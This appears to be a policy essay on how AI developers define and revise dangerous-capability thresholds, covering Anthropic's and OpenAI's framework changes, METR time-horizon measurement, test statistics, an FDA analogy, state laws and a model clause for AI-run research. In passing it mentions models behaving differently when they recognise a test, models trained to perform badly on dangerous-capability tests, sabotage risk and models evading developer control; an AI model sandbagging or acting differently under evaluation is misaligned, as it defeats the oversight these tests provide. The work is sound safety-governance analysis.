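Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress that autumn. Decrypt reported in October that the company saw no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

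Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer models, or speaking more loosely than the October report. But both accounts could be true of the same period. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall rate stayed the same. Whether that crosses a threshold depends on what the threshold compares progress with, and Anthropic had changed its comparison in July.

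### How the wording changed

| Anthropic's policy | What would cross the threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No threshold for AI research; the nearest one concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or that dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute |
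| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels with different safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same replacement of staff, or progress at twice that rate and also twice the fastest rate sustained without such help |

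The biggest loosening came in February 2026. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold. The company kept part of the safeguard attached to it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that the model was unlikely to cause harm by pursuing its own goals, and the company had already promised sabotage risk reports for its strongest models. Version 3.0 made such sabotage a separate threshold.

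Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, Kwa's economic models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, but if Kwa is right, the threshold had already been crossed under the productivity reading, which Anthropic rejected.

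In July Anthropic added the second comparison. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and that AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, which satisfies April's comparison, but it is no faster than before, so it fails July's. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI progress starts to reinforce itself, and that steady progress gives little reason to expect this. The July revision also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

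An extra condition can only make a threshold harder to meet. This one took effect on 8 July, a week before the date for which METR calculated a factor of 1.97. The public figures don't show whether Anthropic would have met the threshold under April's wording.

OpenAI rewrote its thresholds for biology and chemistry three months before it applied one of them to ChatGPT agent.

| OpenAI's framework | "High" capability | "Critical" capability |
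|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone to create a known one, or completes the whole process for a novel threat without people |
| April 2025 | Enables novices with a basic technical background to create a known threat, through meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or novel threat without people |

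The 2025 version is looser in some ways. A model that helped an expert develop a new but only moderately dangerous threat would have counted as High in 2023 but might meet neither level in 2025. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the category. The comparison with the tools of 2021 is stricter, because it stops the baseline from rising as AI improves. Without a fixed year, each model might give only slightly more help than the last, and none would ever reach the threshold.

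In February 2025, before it rewrote the threshold, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. The new version kept the condition about novices, and OpenAI applied it in July. The company therefore doesn't appear to have loosened the part of the threshold it was about to reach.

### Whether developers loosened the rules

Critics focus mainly on what developers promised to do at a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of abandoning many of its commitments in February 2026, including the one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises some safeguards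 whatever its competitors do. It recommends more demanding safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Anthropic's reason is that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, argues that the original strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to say so publicly.

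The argument about competition may be right, but it was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who relied on the promise have a fair complaint even if the new policy is wiser. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered a model that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording makes the threshold easier to reach by lowering the level of damage to one comparable to COVID-19, but harder to reach by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

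Anthropic has also published its changes with reasons, so it hasn't moved the goalposts silently. Its changes to the research threshold are harder to defend than a sceptic's decision to ask for a better test, because the company wrote the rule, held the private data and would bear the burden of crossing the threshold. Three revisions in five months, while its own estimates were approaching two, would look suspicious even if each was an honest clarification.

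The declaration in November is some evidence against the worst interpretation. A company that changed the wording only to avoid crossing the threshold would probably not have announced four months later, based on a forecast, that it had crossed it. But by then, crossing the threshold required much less of the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the threshold now commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. In the decision rule, a smaller C lowers the probability at which a company should act. Anthropic could declare the threshold met on uncertain evidence partly because the declaration no longer required it to stop.

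## Writing a threshold that stays decided

Anthropic rewrote its research threshold three times in five months, partly to settle questions the earlier wording left open. Drafters can't foresee every such question, but they can answer most of them before anyone knows which answer will be convenient.

### An outcome that testers can observe

A threshold for "advanced scientific reasoning" would bring the dispute about reasoning into the policy. Someone who judges by new proofs could say models had passed it in May 2026, while someone who requires faithful written steps could say they hadn't. The dispute over planning came closer to ending because a program could check whether a plan worked.

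It is better for a threshold to name the event people fear. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, does this by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators merged that definition into this one.

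Nobody can test for 50 deaths, though, so the drafter has to choose an earlier event that testers can observe and that makes the harm much more likely. For biological weapons, that event might be people with a biology degree but no laboratory experience growing a harmless virus within eight weeks with the model's help. Any critics who think the harmless virus is a poor substitute for a dangerous one should say so while the threshold is still a draft.

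The California definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. Because AI models don't count as public sources here, the baseline doesn't rise as models improve. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has the same effect.

### Tasks, harness, effort and baseline

Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards at "a time horizon of ten hours". The time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

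Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which is over the threshold. But about 15% of the tasks are public, and METR (2026) found that leaving them out cut this model's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. The human times are uncertain too. METR bases them mostly on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours. All these choices are defensible, so a developer that hasn't committed to one can pick whichever gives the answer it wants.

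The kind of work matters even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because it relies on extrapolation and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, if a threshold specifies a time horizon but not the kind of work, people could disagree by a factor of 30 or more about whether a system has met it.

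A drafter should specify the version of the task set, the harness, the scoring rule and the people whose times or results serve as the baseline. Elicitation is harder to specify, because the prompts that suit one model may not suit the next, but the drafter can set a procedure and a minimum effort. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one procedure. Staff choose a harness and deal with spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, and check whether it cheated or ran out of its token budget.

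Testers should put in at least as much effort as a capable misuser could. If someone later gets a better result with more effort, that result should count. However, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that no test before release can bound what a system will do if it improves through repeated attempts afterward. Epoch AI has had models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly to look for this kind of learning, and by August 2026 it had seen little or none.

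### When a test runs out

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even an expanded set as "nearly saturated". As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not have shown whether the model had crossed a policy's 40-hour threshold. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

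The replacement came on 20 November, when METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

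For the six months between METR's warning and its update, a developer with a threshold well above 16 hours would have had no working version of this test. The policy should specify in advance what happens in such a gap. One workable rule is that once a model passes 80% of a test, the test stops counting as evidence of safety, and the developer must treat the threshold as reached until a successor test rules it out. This gives the developer a reason to fund the successor early.

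The drafter also has to say how results on the two tests relate, which is harder than adding longer tasks to the old scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The safest way to link two tests is to run several of the same models on both.

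### How much a failed test rules out

Suppose testers give a model 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5%. At a rate of 5%, a user who makes 100 independent tries has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that 100 tries have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, the testers would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

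A threshold should state how many tries it allows for, and the number should be much higher for hacking than for laboratory work. An attacker trying to break into a computer knows at once whether a try has worked and can make thousands of them. Someone following a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out that the instructions were wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one task usually aren't. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If testers run ten tasks six times each and the model fails every run, they have 60 failures but may have learned little more than if they had run each task once. Ten independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

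Broken tasks are also a problem because, in a test for a dangerous ability, a task that nobody could complete counts as a failure and makes the model look safer. METR (2026) estimated that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. Testers should have to show that each task is possible, for instance by having an expert complete it. Failures are also weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers this among other difficulties for oversight.

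### Unclear evidence and the person who decides

A policy needs a rule for unclear evidence, such as METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which was just below two with an interval that extended above it. Anthropic had not reached a threshold of two if the rule uses the central estimate or requires the whole interval to lie above two. But if the threshold counts as reached unless the whole interval lies below two, Anthropic had reached it.

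For a severe harm, the last of these rules is usually right, given the consequences of the two possible mistakes. A developer that adopts it should publish its finding as "ruled out", "not ruled out" or "established". If the finding is "not ruled out", the developer should also set a date for a new test.

An interval captures only part of the uncertainty. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Someone has to judge what the evidence shows, and the policy should name that person. They should see the unredacted evidence, have no stake in the release and publish their reasons by a deadline. If they miss the deadline, the safeguards should apply.

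### A regulator that binds itself

Drug companies face a similar problem, because a trial can take years and the regulator might decide at the end that the trial measured the wrong thing. In the United States, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to agree beforehand on the design and size of certain trials. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* describes the procedure. Under guidance the FDA issued in 2002, the agreement is in writing and neither side can change it alone once the trial has begun, except that the director of the reviewing division may do so after identifying "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug.

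The FDA has seldom used this exception. CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* reports that the agency had rescinded fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997. The best-known case involved Vascepa, a purified fish oil. Its maker, Amarin, had agreed with the FDA on a trial that measured triglycerides, a kind of fat in the blood, and the drug lowered them as hoped. In 2013, after the trial finished, the FDA withdrew the agreement because it no longer accepted lower triglycerides as evidence of a lower risk of heart disease. A later trial counted heart attacks and strokes directly and found that Vascepa reduced them, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in 2019.

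The FDA had reasonable doubts about whether the first trial's measurement was good enough evidence, so the later success doesn't show that it was wrong to reopen the question. But FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* notes that each withdrawal makes the scheme less valuable, particularly when the trial is finished or nearly finished. The 2002 guidance didn't explain what would count as a substantial scientific issue, and BIO (2016), the biotechnology industry's trade association, asked for a fuller description. According to Premier Research, a contractor that runs trials, the FDA's revised guidance gives examples, including new data that cast doubt on the clinical relevance of what the trial measures.

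AI thresholds could copy most of this: a written agreement before the results, a named official who can reopen it, and a narrow ground for doing so, with examples. Other parts of the arrangement don't carry over so easily:

- The FDA is separate from the company. An AI developer usually writes its own threshold, runs the tests and makes the decision, so it can't bind itself in the same way without an outsider.
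- If a drug trial fails or gives an unclear result, the company normally can't sell the drug for that use. An AI developer can usually release its model unless somebody shows a reason not to.
- A drug stays the same during its trial. AI developers may replace a model within months, and the test may saturate just as fast.
- A drug company wants to find an effect and will design its trial to detect one. An AI developer that tests for danger hopes to find nothing, and a careless test makes that more likely.

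Because of the last difference, an agreement about AI testing has to specify a minimum effort, whereas a drug company has its own reasons to make that effort.

### What current rules fix

Three American states now regulate the largest AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) considers their laws very similar apart from the audits that Illinois requires. In 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply with its AI Act.

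| | Who sets the thresholds | Changes to the framework | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Developer describes how it uses third parties |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Publish with a justification | A new state office can make rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
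| EU code of practice | The developer, using measurable levels of capability | Keep a dated record with reasons | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions |

The California law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law is much less exact about abilities. It requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds and test against them, but it doesn't specify where the thresholds should be, how hard testers must try or what to do if the evidence is unclear.

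Under the EU code, signatories who use risk levels must include at least one that their model hasn't reached. Their testers should draw out as much capability from the model as realistic misusers could.

Under California's rule, a developer could also loosen a threshold, release a model that the old wording would have covered, and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. The Illinois law has the same 30-day limit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's developers must also justify material changes, as Davis Polk explains, but justifying a change doesn't require an outsider's consent.

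Audits may help less than people expect. Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois audit as checking compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework's threshold was too loose. California legislators considered audits starting in 2030, according to Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee papers, but left them out of the final law.

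New York may have the most room to add detail, because a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under the RAISE Act, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. However, the fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

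A California provision requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. This would make later disputes easier to resolve.

### A clause for AI-run research

A typical vague threshold might read, "We will apply stronger safeguards once our models can substantially automate AI research." The table gives a clause that a company could adopt instead. Its numbers are illustrative, and a company might have good reasons to choose others.

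| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The company's AI systems, with no human help after the initial brief, complete at least 20% of AI research projects that would each take one researcher about a month. |
| Tasks | An outside tester draws 60 projects at random from those that staff finished in the past six months. The systems have not trained on them, and receive the company's files as they stood when each project began. |
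| Baseline | Three senior researchers estimate how long each project would take with the software tools of 2022. The tester uses the middle estimate. |
| Harness and effort | The tester uses the best harness available inside the company and spends at least four weeks improving results on 20 other projects. Each attempt gets as much computing as the original project used. |
| Pass mark | Two researchers who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work judge it at least as useful as the original. A third decides if they disagree. |
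| Decision | A panel of three sees all the evidence and publishes its finding within 30 days. The company chooses one member, a government testing institute chooses another, and those two choose the third. |
| Unclear evidence | Up to 6 successes: ruled out. From 7 to 17: not ruled out. From 18: established. The safeguards apply from 7 successes, or if the panel misses its deadline. After "not ruled out", the tester repeats the test within six months on 120 projects. |
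| Timing | The tester runs the test every six months, and before the company puts a much stronger system to work on research. |
| Replacement | If the company can't supply 60 suitable projects, or the reviewers disagree on more than a quarter of them, the panel chooses a new test and runs it on two systems that took the old one. The safeguards apply until the new test gives a result. |
| Amendment | The company publishes a proposed change 90 days ahead, and the panel must approve it. No change applies to a system already in testing or awaiting a decision. |

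The ranges follow from the 20% in the first row. A system that could complete exactly 20% of such projects would complete six or fewer out of 60 only about 3% of the time, so a result that low is good evidence that the true rate is below 20%. A system with a true rate of 5% would be cleared about 97% of the time.

The clause would also produce false alarms. A system with a true success rate of 10%, half the threshold, would trigger the safeguards about 39% of the time. On 120 projects, with a limit of 16 successes, that falls to about 9%, which is why the second test is larger. A company that wants fewer false alarms can start with the larger test, but it would cost more. Epoch AI identifies cost and realism as the main obstacles to testing AI research ability, since the most important work happens inside the companies and uses a lot of computing. Using a company's own projects makes the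 test more realistic but doesn't reduce its cost. Sixty attempts would use as much computing as about five years of one researcher's experiments.

The baseline is the weakest part of the clause, because as researchers rely more on AI, they will find it harder to estimate how long a project would have taken without it. The clause also measures completed projects, but the worry is faster progress, and AI might speed up research a great deal while people still direct every project. METR found that AI-designed tests weren't useful to its staff, which suggests that systems could fail many whole projects while helping with most of the work. A cautious company would add a second clause on the rate of progress, with its own rule for unclear evidence, and apply the safeguards if either clause is met.

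### Objections

A developer would usually prefer its model to fail a test for a dangerous ability. It is therefore more likely to use weak elicitation, or to train the model to refuse or perform badly on anything that resembles the test, than to train it to pass. The clause guards against weak elicitation by giving the work to an outside tester, who should also be able to use a version of the model without refusal training and to train it further. Critics of fixed tests often warn that developers will train their models to pass them. If a developer did train its systems to complete unfamiliar month-long projects, those systems would have the ability that the threshold is about, and the safeguards should apply.

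A more serious worry is that a bad threshold will become fixed. The company might have to maintain expensive safeguards against a danger that turned out to be small, or the threshold might miss a danger that nobody had thought of. If companies could tighten a threshold at once but almost never loosen it, they would write a loose one at the start, or none at all. The 90-day route keeps loosening possible but makes it slow and public. It would also help if the threshold lapsed after two years unless the panel renewed it, because somebody would then have to defend it regularly. Neither measure helps if the panel and the company share a mistaken idea of the danger.

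Reopening a decision is sometimes justified even when the rules were clear, as it was for Vascepa, so the amendment rule in the table should allow an exception. The panel should be able to reopen a finding when new evidence shows that the test didn't measure the outcome, for example because the tasks were faulty, the model used a shortcut or the harness discarded information the model needed. Disappointment with the result should not be enough. Whoever asks for the change should also have to make a prediction that the new test could prove wrong, which is Lakatos's criterion applied to a safety policy. Any safeguards already in place should stay while the panel considers the request.
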